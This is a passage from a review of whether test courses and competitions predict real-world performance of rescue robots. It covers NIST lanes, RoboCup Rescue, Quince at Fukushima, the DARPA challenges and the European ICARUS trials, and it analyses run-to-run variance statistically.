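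All these figures apply to one robot configuration, with one operator, on one apparatus at one setting. The repetitions may not be independent, because they take place on the same afternoon and a loosening track becomes more likely to come off with each repetition.

### Competitions, exercises and courses for legged robots

RoboCup Rescue, the rescue league of the RoboCup championship, uses 20 of NIST's ground tests as its challenges, and the competitions help NIST refine its prototypes. At the 2017 event in Nagoya, Japan, teams completed almost 500 trials in four days, partly because NIST had trained them to administer one another's tests. The winners each did at least 15 different 30-minute trials. Teams plan their own tests each day. Under the rules of the RoboCupRescue Robot League (2023), a team whose robot gets stuck takes a two-minute penalty and restarts at the beginning of the obstacle.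 Both practices suit the league's stated aim of having teams learn what their robots can do, but a league score depends partly on resets that a disaster would not allow.

NIST has also held eight exercises at training sites for federal rescue teams, including Disaster City in Texas. More than 120 robots have taken part, running the standard lanes first and then working with responders in mock disasters. NIST advises that a robot should pass on every standard terrain before it goes onto the rubble pile.

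NIST places its test apparatus inside larger scenarios to link the lanes with realistic work. At a former missile site in Maryland, for example, robots read targets on barrels in an underground silo with uneven floors and poor radio reception. In another task, a robot started 150 metres from a commuter bus, boarded it and tried to remove packages from under the seats, on the seats and on the overhead shelf. Comparing results in the silo with results in an ordinary lane would show how much performance drops when the surroundings get worse. However, when NIST does not run a scenario strictly, it treats it as a demonstration and leaves it out of its database of robot capabilities. This keeps the database consistent, but it also excludes some of the few results that could show whether performance in the lanes predicts performance in more realistic conditions.

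Jacoff, who directs the tests, wrote in his 2022 slides that stepfields were the most expensive test his team built and that legged robots needed something easier to rearrange. His team has tried plastic crates stacked and tied together to form a slope or a pyramid. Turning over every second crate leaves holes, so the robot has to place each foot precisely. The four-legged robot Spot has practised on these crates. The stacks are unsuitable for tracked robots of any size, so they cannot be used to compare legs with tracks. The crate course was not among the published standards in September 2025. In 2023 a robotics conference held the first Autonomous Quadruped Robot Challenge, a contest for four-legged robots that NIST counts among its newest competitions.

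Tests of handling objects are also less advanced. NIST's 2022 slides listed only one published dexterity standard, for inspecting a row of targets. Eight more dexterity tests were in preparation, including one for turning objects, which the robot at the German chemical plant had to do to open the valve.

### The designers' case

Each NIST test isolates a single capability, so that a failure points to something an engineer can fix. NIST does not present any of the tests as a simulation of a disaster. The materials are cheap, so other laboratories can easily copy the test lanes. NIST writes that its procedures "are not intended to surprise anybody". A surprise would make a trial more realistic but would make two robots harder to compare, since only the first would face it unprepared. NIST recommends choosing 20 or more tests to match a job, and a reliable robot can complete them in less than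 a week.

The approach has clearly improved some robots. A military buyer wanted small robots that soldiers could throw over a wall, so NIST built a test with a 2.4-metre wall. After each throw, the robot had to drive to a target, read labels and relay sounds. Developers reluctantly threw their robots, saw what broke, and redesigned wheels and sprockets. NIST believes the robots would almost certainly have failed in the field without this process, which is plausible, though there was no group of untested robots for comparison. Tadokoro told NIST that his robot Quince, which later explored the upper floors of a reactor building at Fukushima, would not have existed without the test methods.

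Buyers also use the results. The same military organisation chose 27 tests to specify a purchase of about $32 million, and Jacoff, Virts and Saidi put the total value of purchases specified with the standards at more than $60 million. Some buyers repeat the tests on delivery. NIST suggests that a delivered robot should reach at least 80% of its original score, which guards against a manufacturer sending a worse machine than the one it demonstrated. Fire crews can also train on the lanes and compare themselves with the developer's expert. These uses are valuable even if the scores predict field results poorly. But the purchases show only that buyers trust the tests, and an expert's score shows the robot's best performance rather than what a fire chief's own crew will achieve with it.

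### Murphy's objections

At the 2000 competition in Austin, Murphy's team gained more experience with NIST's first course than any other team, and it made over 20 recommendations for improving the course and the scoring of competitions. After the World Trade Center attack, she and two colleagues judged that the course had fallen short of its aim. Both assessments are of that early course, a mock ruin. The standard lanes came later and have a narrower purpose, but the European ICARUS team still considers such tests too far from practical operations.

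Xuesu Xiao and Murphy (2018) offer a way to describe what a test leaves out. In *A review on snake robot testbeds in granular and restricted maneuverability spaces*, they examined 31 papers covering 12 snake robots and 20 test set-ups. They began with scale, defined as the narrowest width of the space divided by the width of the robot. A tracked robot would have trouble turning round at a scale below 2, and below 1 the robot has to burrow. They then checked whether each set-up varied four of Murphy's attributes for describing rubble: slope, turns, surface, and changes from one kind of space to another.

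Most of the set-ups were pipes, boards with pegs or simple obstacles, and researchers had built each one for a particular robot. Few had slopes, and no study examined how the surface affected performance, although Xiao and Murphy note that a mixture of dirt and water had stopped robots from climbing stairs at both the World Trade Center and Fukushima. Some papers reported a single successful run, but one reported over 100 attempts by a snake robot 2 inches (5 centimetres) thick to roll over an obstacle. The robot easily crossed obstacles under 1 inch high and could not cross any above 4.25 inches (11 centimetres).

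Operators could also see the robot directly in all the tests, which is a serious flaw in testing a snake robot. Its camera sits on a body that constantly moves and twists, so driving by camera alone is much harder than driving while watching the robot. Xiao and Murphy concluded that it was "not clear how effective these testbeds are for predicting" performance in the field.

That conclusion applies to the researchers' own set-ups, not to NIST's standard tests, which keep the operator out of sight. NIST had a suitable test, a stack of spaces that a robot enters from above, but Xiao and Murphy found no report of anyone trying a snake robot in it. Their review partly supports NIST's use of standard tests, because it shows how hard it is to compare results when each laboratory builds its own course.

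Standard lanes can make it hard to compare the designs of robots of different sizes. NIST advises buyers to choose a lane width that matches the place where they will work, whatever the size of the robot. A lane 1.2 metres wide is twice the width of a robot 60 centimetres across, but 24 times the width of a snake robot 5 centimetres thick. If the snake does better, the reason may be its size rather than its design. That distinction matters to an engineer choosing between two ways of moving, though a fire chief may not care about it. Xiao and Murphy therefore recommend two kinds of test, one that copies the intended site closely and another that adjusts to the robot's size.

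### Test scores and field results

Neither NIST's publications nor the other studies discussed here correlate robots' scores on the standard tests with their results in exercises or at disasters. The closest evidence comes from one robot, Karo, which a laboratory in Qazvin, Iran, built around the RoboCup Rescue tests. Habibian, Dadvar and colleagues ran it 20 times on each league test it was equipped for (*Design and implementation of a maxi-sized mobile robot (Karo) for rescue missions*, 2021). Its scores were well above the league's 2016 average in every group of tests except exploration, where it skipped two tests that required full autonomy.

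The team then took Karo to a fire department's training ground, where it passed 10 of 13 tests. On stairs with heavy debris, the motors needed more current than their electronics could supply. In a smoky corridor, neither the cameras nor the laser scanner could detect a way through. When the robot was on the third floor and its operator on the first, the operator's commands arrived too late for safe driving.

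Karo had done particularly well on the league's debris-strewn stairs, which had almost the same width and slope as the fire department's. But the fire department's stairs were not wooden, and the debris lay at random. Karo managed them with moderate debris and failed with heavy debris. The league result thus correctly predicted that Karo could climb stairs with debris on them, but not how much debris it could handle. The other two failures involved smoke and radio transmission through floors, which the league's driving tests did not cover. Karo also wore out faster at the training ground. Its specification lists 210 minutes for unpacking and assembly, whereas Murphy says a robot team has about 20 minutes to get working.

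The training ground was still a test site, and the team needed only two successful runs to pass each driving test. An earlier robot from the same laboratory, NAJI-I, went to a real disaster site after the 2003 earthquake in Bam, Iran. It could not get over the irregular obstacles there, and the laboratory gave its next robot movable flippers to help it climb.

Results from one robot cannot show whether robots with higher test scores do better in the field, and results from a small group would also be inconclusive. If ten robots completed both the tests and a realistic exercise, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be zero. With 30 robots, the same correlation would give an interval from 0.31 to 0.79. More than 100 robots have taken NIST's tests, which is enough for such a study, but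 there is no matching set of field results.

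## 2011–2021: Fukushima and the DARPA competitions

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions scattered radioactive rubble over the site. People could work near the reactors only briefly, so robots did much of the work there. One of them, Quince, had an unusually strong record on test courses. The accident prompted the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to stage a robot competition, with finals in 2015. In its next competition, which ended in 2021, DARPA kept the courses secret from the teams.

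### Reactor robots in storage

The first machines worked outdoors. From 22 March, crews used concrete pumps, some adapted for remote control, to pour cooling water. From 6 April, they cleared rubble with unmanned diggers and dump trucks, which had removed about 20,000 cubic metres by November, Asama (2021) reports in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima*. The first robots to enter the reactor buildings were two American PackBots, the model that rescue teams had turned down in New York. They went in on 17 April, more than five weeks after the tsunami.

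Japan had built robots for this kind of accident. After workers at a nuclear fuel plant accidentally started a chain reaction in 1999, three organisations developed robots for future emergencies. *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system* (Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama, 2017) reports that one series, called RESQ, was still in its transport containers in 2011, but for lack of money nobody had maintained the robots or trained operators. The earthquake had damaged the manufacturer's premises, the original engineer had left, and some parts were no longer available. According to *Japanese robots long gone before Fukushima accident*, the power companies had seen no need for such robots because they firmly believed that accidents did not happen at nuclear plants.

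Kawatsuma and colleagues later concluded that even well-maintained RESQ robots would not have suited the site. They rebuilt one of them, renamed JAEA-3, to look for radiation hot spots, and had it ready near the end of May. They then learned that people in protective suits and full face masks would have to carry it along a corridor full of hoses and cables and through an opening 70 centimetres wide. The team split the system into five units, most of them light enough for one person to carry, and the robot went into the building on 23 September. The designers had foreseen the journey to the plant but not the need to carry the robot indoors, which delayed its use by nearly four months.

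Germany has had a standby team since 1977 and France since 1988. Their operators train regularly and can take robots to a nuclear accident within 24 hours. Without such a team, a good test result goes out of date, because it applies only to a robot in working order with a practised operator.

### Quince

Quince had a long test record. Its predecessor, Kenaf, won the mobility contest at RoboCup Rescue in 2007 and 2009 and crossed the concrete rubble at Disaster City in Texas, according to NEDO, the Japanese agency that funded Kenaf. The laboratory's own page, fuRo's *Quince*, lists a demonstration by Quince at Disaster City in the same month as the tsunami. The robot weighs about 26 kilograms and has four swivelling tracked flippers for climbing stairs.

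The robot's developers modified it heavily before delivering it in June. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they added a radiation meter, replaced a camera that had moving parts, and exposed the electronics to gamma rays to see whether they would survive. They also simplified the controls because the plant's staff, who were novices, would be driving. Radio signals did not reach into the reactor buildings, so they fitted a communications cable.

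On 24 June Quince failed to sample contaminated water in a basement or install a water gauge there. In July it surveyed the third floor of the unit 2 reactor building and helped a PackBot check a cooling system. On 20 October, on its sixth mission, it reached the fifth floor of unit 2 and completed its survey, but on the way down it stopped on the third floor and never left the building.

Accounts of Quince's loss differ slightly. Asama attributes it to communication problems, and Nuclear Engineering International to a snagged cable. Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reports that the robot got stuck first and lost communication later. A cable that caught and then broke would fit all three accounts. Nobody could retrieve the robot. It had measured 40 millisieverts an hour on that floor, a rate at which a worker would reach the usual annual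 limit of 50 millisieverts in 75 minutes.

Radiation is unlikely to have stopped the electronics. *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (Asama, 2024) describes a later experiment in which four cameras of one model failed at doses between 141 and 224 grays. For gamma rays, a gray is roughly a sievert, so at the level Quince measured, even the camera that failed at the lowest dose would have lasted about 3,500 hours.

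The mobility contests had predicted the driving fairly well, since Quince climbed to the fifth floor of a damaged reactor building. But a mobility prize doesn't show that a robot can pull hundreds of metres of cable up several flights of stairs and back. In RoboCup's *The robot that worked in Fukushima* (2013), team leader Satoshi Tadokoro recalls fearing instead that the robot would fall on the steep stairs. Eiji Koyanagi, one of the developers, told Kon, in *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed*, "We weren't able to find out enough about the site." The next two Quinces had radios as well as cables, so that one robot could approach another that had shut down and restart it.

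### Rehearsals on a mock-up

Engineers can now rehearse much of this work. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's test hall at Naraha, near the plant, has a practice staircase, a water pool, and a replica of part of a reactor's containment, the sealed structure around the reactor vessel. Asama recommends testing and advance investigation because many of the robots at Fukushima were prototypes entering places nobody had seen since the accident.

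The effort to remove melted fuel from unit 2 shows how much a rehearsal can miss. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the plant, planned to take the first sample in 2022 with an arm 18 metres long and weighing 4.6 tonnes. After delays, it switched to a simpler telescopic device, and its crews practised on a mock-up. They stopped the first attempt, in August 2024, because workers had misordered the pipes that push the device into the containment. In September the device's cameras stopped sending pictures. TEPCO replaced them and retrieved a fragment of about 0.7 grams in November. After a second sample in April 2025, the total was still under a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

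A mission can largely succeed even if the robot never comes back. In April 2015, one robot got stuck inside the unit 1 containment after about two-thirds of its planned route. TEPCO had always meant to use it only once, and it had already sent back pictures, temperatures and radiation readings. Quince finished its survey before it stopped, so TEPCO got most of what it wanted from both missions.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

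DARPA launched its Robotics Challenge in 2012 to develop robots that could work in a place like Fukushima, among doors, stairs and tools made for people. Most of the tasks at the finals, held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, were easier than those the agency had first announced. Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018) list both sets of tasks in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*.

| Announced in 2012 | Set at the finals in 2015 |
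|---|---|
| Get into a vehicle and drive it | Drive a vehicle and get out of it (two tasks) |
| Cross a rubble pile, and clear debris from a doorway (two tasks) | Cross rubble or get through debris (one task) |
| Open a door and go in | Open a door and go in |
| Climb an industrial ladder and cross a catwalk | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete panel with a power tool | Cut a hole in plasterboard with a power tool |
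| Find a leaking pipe and close a valve near it | Turn a valve |
| Replace a cooling pump | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | A "surprise" task, involving a plug or a switch |

Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* criticized the competition for keeping only one of its original eight tasks unchanged. Crews could place the robot in the vehicle before the clock started, and all but one of the vehicles had modifications to help the robot drive or get out.

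DARPA limited communication between the robots and their operators so that the robots would have to do more on their own. The only permanent connection carried 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph took 83 seconds to arrive. A faster link opened from time to time, but Spenko and colleagues point out that the interruptions followed a predictable pattern and that a team could use as many operators as it liked. Most teams therefore relied on people more than DARPA had hoped.

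Each team had one run a day, with an hour to finish. Each task was worth one point, the better run counted, and time decided ties. Three teams scored all eight points, on a course that a healthy adult could have done in under ten minutes. The South Korean team KAIST won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, with a robot that could walk upright or kneel and roll on wheels. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) took 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). CHIMP, a four-limbed robot from Carnegie Mellon University, came third in 55 minutes 15 seconds (Spice, *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge*, 2015).

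The public mostly remembers the robots' falls at the 2015 competition. IEEE Spectrum described crews rushing in with a gantry to lift them upright, which the rules allowed. Only one robot in the whole competition, CHIMP, got up by itself. Humanoids have improved a lot since then. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that IHMC's current robot goes through doors automatically in tens of seconds, whereas in 2015 operators supervised every step.

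The ranking depended heavily on that permission to help. Christopher Atkeson, whose team entered a two-legged Atlas robot, collected explanations of errors from other teams and reviewed the videos. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, names two entries, among those that attempted every task, that would have got through both days if nobody could have reached the robots. They were CHIMP and Atkeson's own team's entry, WPI-CMU. By that standard, neither the winner nor the runner-up would have been of use at a disaster. The result is self-serving, but ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* confirms that WPI-CMU attempted every task without a fall or a rescue and scored 14 of the 16 points available over two days.

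### What practice had missed

IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had all built copies of the course and tested their robots on them extensively, but all three still had software bugs at the finals that caused falls or other trouble. One bug helped cause the fall of IHMC's robot on the stairs on the first day, although the team had taken particular care over its software.

Small differences from the practice set-up caused as much trouble. KAIST had difficulty with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had long been stable in its practice replica, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. A Japanese team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres. Atkeson and colleagues add that most teams had programmed only one plan for each task, since they knew in advance what kind of door,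 valve and vehicle to expect.

Some of the trouble came from failed communication links to the robots. WPI-CMU lost contact for at least six minutes in a zone where DARPA had promised a full connection. CHIMP lost its link while driving and crashed the car, although its programmers could easily have made it stop by itself. These unplanned failures resembled what happened to Quince more closely than DARPA's scheduled interruptions did.

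Operators also made many of the errors. The top six teams all reported a major operator mistake that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson's team looked for cases where robots fell because they moved too fast and found none, but hurrying did make the operators careless. The team had entered the contest thinking that the robots were the problem and came to blame the operators instead, though it also credits them with most of the good performances. The evidence consists of voluntary reports, so it gives a good idea of the kinds of error but not of their frequency.

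WPI-CMU guarded against falls with a program that estimated the forces on the robot and froze it when they looked wrong, so the operator had time to step in. During the drilling task, the program stopped the robot after it had begun to push itself over, and the operator brought it back into balance.

Practice results could also be too pessimistic. At the rehearsal before the finals, IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks because DARPA did not allow safety ropes and they feared that a fall would wreck their robots. Their rehearsal results were therefore far below what both teams could do. The German team NimbRo skipped the stairs at the finals for lack of development time, then climbed stairs in its laboratory directly afterwards in 149 seconds, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018). That success is weak evidence of how the robot would have done at the finals, because in the laboratory it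 climbed familiar stairs with no time limit and no earlier tasks to complete.

Results were steadier from one stage of the competition to the next, at least for IHMC, which came first in the preliminary simulation contest and second in both the 2013 trials and the finals. The course became much harder between the trials and the finals. At the trials, the robots had power cables and constant communication. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, only three of the 16 teams there scored more than half the points. At the finals, ten of 23 did. A team's general competence may carry over between tests better than any particular behaviour of its robot, but one team's placings are weak evidence for that.

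### The Subterranean Challenge

In DARPA's next competition, the Subterranean Challenge, teams could not build a replica of the course because they had not seen it beforehand. The competition ended in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky, where DARPA had built a course of tunnels, underground city rooms and cave passages. Each team sent in a group of walking, driving and flying robots under a single human supervisor, who stayed outside and often had no contact with the robots.

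In the deciding run, the robots had an hour to search for 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and heated dummies that stood in for survivors. A team earned a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres, so a robot that saw a dummy but had lost track of its own position earned no point for it. Eight teams took part with real robots. CERBERUS, an international university team, and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 of a possible 40, and CERBERUS won because it reached that score first. MARBLE came third with 18.

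A score of this kind does not show how close the robots came to serious failure. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search* (2022) reports on 16 missions modelled on the challenge, some with an operator and some without. In one autonomous run, a four-legged Spot robot got into a position where an operator said a person would normally have rescued it. Operators also prevented trouble, for instance by taking care when several robots started up close together. One operator suspected that robots had entered dangerous places unnoticed because the operator's display did not show the terrain in enough detail.

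### Does a hidden course predict better?

The argument for hiding the course is strong but limited. A longer drill bit caused trouble for the eventual winner in Pomona, and Spenko and colleagues note that several teams blamed failures on late, minor changes to a task. A robot tuned so closely to one drill will perform better on a published course than in a building its team has not measured. A hidden course removes that advantage, so the score comes closer to the robot's real success rate on the kind of obstacle the organisers have chosen. The surprise task in Pomona was a mild version of this, but it was worth only one point in eight and the teams knew roughly what to expect.

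However, a hidden course works only once, because every team knows it afterwards. Organisers can therefore give each team only one or two runs, whereas NIST asks for up to 30 repetitions of a single task. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) shows how much one robot's results can vary. In 33 timed runs of a bomb-disposal exercise, the humanoid Valkyrie succeeded 19 times, fell ten times and got stuck in an awkward stance four times. In two independent runs, a robot with that success rate would succeed twice 33% of the time, fail twice 18% of the time and succeed once 49% of the time.

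Rankings based on one or two runs can also be wrong. Suppose one robot completes each of eight tasks 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, with each task independent of the others. If each robot runs once, the better robot wins 58% of the time, they tie 25% of the time, and the worse robot wins 17% of the time. If the organisers count the better of two runs, as DARPA did in Pomona, the worse robot wins only 12% of the time, but ties rise to 34%. If they added up the points from nine runs each, the worse robot would win less than 5% of the time.

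A course with 40 objects gives more information than one with eight tasks, though less than it seems. If a team had an independent 57.5% chance of finding each object, its score would average 23 with a standard deviation of about three. The gap between first and third place in Louisville was five points, and two equally good teams could easily finish that far apart by luck. The chances were not in fact independent, since a robot that breaks down early misses everything beyond that point. A different team won each round of the Subterranean Challenge: Explorer in mine tunnels in 2019, CoSTAR in an unfinished nuclear power station in 2020 and CERBERUS in Louisville. The setting, the teams' improvements between rounds and chance could each explain the different results.

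Mature robots may vary less from run to run. At the 2022 finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for robots that let a person see, touch and act from a distance, 12 teams completed two runs. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) found their scores fairly consistent between the two. However, four teams finished all ten tasks, and only two of them did so on both runs.

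The organisers of a hidden course still decide what goes into it, and more runs would not change that. Secrecy stops a team from preparing for a particular staircase, but the staircase will not have a snagging cable on it unless the organisers think of one. In the earlier example with robots A and B, hiding the course makes the 95% more trustworthy but does not change *c*, the share of field conditions that the tests cover. Organisers could raise *c* by taking hazards from accounts of real deployments. Quince's cable and the unplanned radio failures in Pomona would be obvious candidates. It is still unknown whether scores on such a course would predict performance at a disaster better than scores on a published one, because none of these competitions has compared its results with later deployments of the same robots.

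## 2012–2024: ICARUS and other European trials with rescue teams

The European Commission paid for staged exercises in which real rescue teams worked with robots, whereas in DARPA's competitions engineers drove the robots and no rescue service was in command. After the earthquakes in L'Aquila, Haiti and Japan, the Commission had concluded that the robots laboratories developed differed greatly from those that crews used in a crisis. It therefore funded ICARUS, a project with a €17.5 million budget. ICARUS ran from February 2012 to January 2016, according to TU Wien's *Integrated Components for Assisted Rescue and Unmanned Search operations*, whose title is the project's full name.

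The project's report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, lists several barriers to rescuers' use of robots. The robots took too long to set up, did not fit into the fire services' command systems, and came with too little training. The ICARUS team also believed that legal and procedural obstacles often kept robots out of use more than technical ones did.

### The robots and the rescuers' demands

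The engineers adapted three kinds of aircraft, two ground robots and three kinds of boat. The aircraft were a solar-powered aeroplane that once stayed up for 81 hours, a rotorcraft for searching outdoors, and a smaller rotorcraft that could fly in through a window. Two kinds of boat carried the third, a motorised capsule that could drive up to people in the water and inflate a four-person life raft.

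*Unmanned Ground Robots for Rescue Tasks* (Berns, Nezhadfard and colleagues, 2017) describes the two ground robots. The large one weighed 4 tonnes and had an arm that could hold a jackhammer, grip debris or lift the small robot onto a roof. The small one was a 60-kilogram bomb-disposal robot with extra cameras and laser scanners. At 53 centimetres wide and 56 high, it would still have been too big for the 30-by-60-centimetre hollow beams that robots searched at the World Trade Center.

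Before building anything, the team asked rescuers what they needed. Doroftei, De Cubber and colleagues (2017), in *User-Centered Design*, report that the whole kit had to fit on two cargo pallets. No package could weigh more than 100 kilograms, because two people might have to unload it without a forklift. Rescuers could spare at most two people to operate all the robots. They also wanted machines that worked in total darkness and withstood dust and water. The large ground robot weighed 40 times the package limit, so under those rules a team could not have flown it to a distant earthquake.

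### How ICARUS scored its robots

The validation method was a compromise between standard tests, such as NIST's, and competitions. Rescuers and engineers spent a week together writing down how they expected to use the robots, and later turned these notes into ten scenarios. Each had a storyline, a checklist of capabilities and a score sheet of metrics. The metrics Doroftei and colleagues describe include the time the large ground robot needed to break through a reinforced concrete slab 2 metres square and 15 centimetres thick, and the difference between the number of victims present and the number the robots detected.

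Before the trials, the rescuers set three levels for each metric: the minimum they would accept, the goal, and a "breakthrough" level. This stopped anyone from lowering the levels later to suit the results. But the engineers also had a say in the scenarios, partly to make sure that these matched "realistic platform or tool capabilities". This avoided wasting rescuers' time on tasks a robot obviously could not do. It may also have excluded the tasks at which the robots were most likely to fail.

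### A shipwreck and an earthquake

The sea trial took place in July 2015 in the Tagus estuary near Lisbon. The organisers closed more than 2 square kilometres of water to other traffic and simulated an explosion on a ferry. In the storyline, rescue teams reached the riverbank 40 minutes after the accident and launched the aeroplane 20 minutes later. It found the groups of people in the water but flew too high to count them. A rotorcraft counted them and guided the capsules, the first of which arrived after 1 hour 40 minutes. When the ferry blocked the radio link to the boats, the aeroplane relayed the signal.

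In *Operational Validation of Search and Rescue Robots* (2017), De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues report that the trial validated 71 of 84 planned capabilities. They do not say whether the other 13 failed or went untested. The U-Ranger, one of the boats designed to run without a crew, always had a person on board for legal and safety reasons, and it could not run at full speed because crewed boats were working nearby.

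The land trials followed in August at an army base in Marche-en-Famenne, Belgium, with a public demonstration on 4 September, according to ICARUS's *News & Events* (2015). B-FAST, Belgium's state rescue team for disasters abroad, was using the exercise to prepare for its international reclassification, so the robots had to fit into the team's real procedures.

At a mock school, the indoor rotorcraft flew in through a broken window while the small ground robot took the corridors. Radio contact inside was poor, so both had to explore semi-autonomously, which was slower, but they finished in time. At a warehouse, the large ground robot lifted the small one to the first floor. An operator who could not see the door then opened it using an exoskeleton, a frame worn on the arm. The robot's arm copied the frame's movements. The teams eventually found every hidden victim, though a dog team located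 one of them under the rubble.

| Level reached | Sea trial (66 metrics) | Land trial (capabilities and metrics combined) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 36 (55%) | 47% |
| Goal | 18 (27%) | 33% |
| Minimum | 11 (17%) | 12% |
| Below minimum | 1 (2%) | Not stated |

The land figures add up to only 92%. De Cubber and colleagues do not explain the remaining 8%, although they write that no score caused a problem for the overall mission. They call the number of breakthroughs an extraordinary achievement, but it could also mean that the rescuers had set the levels low, since few of them had seen a robot work well. The judges were also not entirely independent. B-FAST was a partner in ICARUS. Two of the chapter's authors worked at Portugal's naval academy, and the Portuguese navy supplied two officers to score the sea trial.

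The Belgian rescuers found the set-up too slow. It took one hour, three times Murphy's limit of 20 minutes. Configuring the radios was the main cause of delay, both at the Belgian base and in Lisbon's harbour, where many other users crowd the airwaves. As De Cubber and colleagues point out, radio traffic differs in every crisis, so a quick set-up at one site would not guarantee a quick one at the next.

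Rehearsal also improved the results. B-FAST had feared that the robots would delay its convoy, and the large ground robot was slower than a truck. The engineers adjusted the balance between remote control and automatic driving until the convoy could move at normal speed for the public demonstration. They would not have had time to do this in a real disaster.

De Cubber and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each scenario, and how much the successes prove depends heavily on that number. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above 5%. The 66 scores from Lisbon are no substitute for repeated runs, because they describe the same few days at sea.

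### One drone in the Bosnian floods

ICARUS took part in the response to a real disaster a year before these trials. In May 2014, the heaviest rain in 120 years of records flooded large parts of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Serbia, killing at least 53 people. In Bosnia, floods and landslides also moved landmines left over from the war of 1992–1995, some by up to 23 kilometres. Belgium's Royal Military Academy sent one drone and a trained operator with B-FAST. In two weeks, the drone made about 20 flights at 13 locations.

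The drone team made its most useful discovery in the town of Orašje, where B-FAST had pumped for days without lowering the water. The drone's pictures showed a broken dike that nobody had noticed. Experts concluded that the break was not natural, and the justice ministry opened a criminal investigation. B-FAST's leader said the drone team had surveyed the area in two hours, while a survey from land and water would have taken about three days.

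The drone also made three-dimensional maps of landslides, which experts at the Bosnian Mine Action Centre used to work out where the mines had gone. A case study from outside the project, *Deploying Drones for Spatial Modeling of Displaced Landmines in Bosnia Herzegovina* (2016), likewise reports that these maps narrowed the search area for demining teams. Neither source reports how many mines crews found because of the maps, so the evidence for the maps' value is mostly the users' own judgement.

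Software flew the drone along its mapping routes while a pilot supervised. The pilot handled take-offs and landings manually because there was hardly any clear, dry ground. Damaged roads made it difficult to move between sites. Sending 500 megabytes through a mobile phone took 67 minutes, compared with less than a minute over the team's own local network. The authorities issued flight permits within half a day, partly because the team already had its paperwork ready. Even so, De Cubber, Balta and colleagues found in *UAS deployment and data processing during the Balkans flooding* that rescuers who liked the drone struggled with the procedures and legal requirements for using one.

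### What the exercises predicted

The Bosnian mission came before the 2015 scores, so it cannot confirm them. It also used different equipment. The drone in Bosnia was a commercial model with an ordinary digital camera, and it could not fly in winds above 10 metres a second, according to a longer paper with the same title by Balta, De Cubber and colleagues (2015). The outdoor rotorcraft in the project's final fleet had a thermal camera, a computer that built maps in flight and a mechanism for dropping rescue kits. De Cubber and colleagues conclude that all the ICARUS tools had proved useful in practice, but the use of one drone in Bosnia cannot establish that.

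Judging by the mission, however, the exercises largely posed the right kinds of problem for drones. In both settings, drones were most useful for providing a quick overview from the air, and data links and landing caused trouble. In Lisbon, too, pilots took off and landed by hand, and the harbour buildings left few places for the aeroplane to land. But none of the ten scenarios involved minefields, washed-out roads or a dike to inspect.

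The ICARUS ground robots had no such test, so there is no field result to compare with their scores. Even after the trials, De Cubber and colleagues wrote that rough terrain and stairs were "still unsolved issues" for ground robots, and that uncrewed boats were not yet proven in very rough seas.

A robot could score well in Belgium with those issues still unsolved. The small ground robot drove down a flight of stairs during the trials, but Berns and colleagues acknowledge that it had great difficulty with steep stairs when carrying all its sensors. They also sometimes lost contact with it inside buildings. They fitted its sensor for detecting living victims only after the demonstrations, so the trials did not test the robot in its final form. The large robot's hydraulic arm never became as precise as they wanted.

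Several organisations that took part in ICARUS decided to buy their own robots, mostly drones. The project's exercises were therefore a reasonable guide to which robots rescuers would adopt, but they provided much less evidence of how a ground robot would perform inside a collapsed building.

Murphy attended the September demonstration as a member of the project's advisory board, so she was well informed but not neutral. She wrote in CRASAR's *ICARUS* (2015) that the project had her "greatest admiration". She praised its physical and operational realism and its close work with rescuers, and was glad to hear its coordinator say that no single robot suits every mission.

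Murphy also doubted one of the project's main assumptions. ICARUS had built a common interface that let a single team control every robot, and its fleet won a prize for coordination at another European competition that month. But in her experience, one agency is unlikely to own ground, air and sea robots. At Fukushima, separate groups worked with different machines, many of which had arrived only because of the accident. If she is right, an exercise with one well-integrated fleet is easier than a real response with borrowed robots.

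Two other European projects, NIFTi and its successor TRADR, did take ground robots to disasters. De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues (2017) mention both in *Introduction to the Use of Robotic Tools for Search and Rescue*. The NIFTi team inspected churches after the 2012 earthquake in northern Italy. After the 2016 earthquake in Amatrice, TRADR's robots produced 3D models of two badly damaged churches there so that engineers could plan how to prop them up. The ground robots of both projects had swivelling flippers, which Berns and colleagues came to think would have suited their own robot better. These missions show that ground robots can help inspect damaged buildings that are still standing, but the robots did not have to search a rubble pile.

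### Three missions from Dortmund

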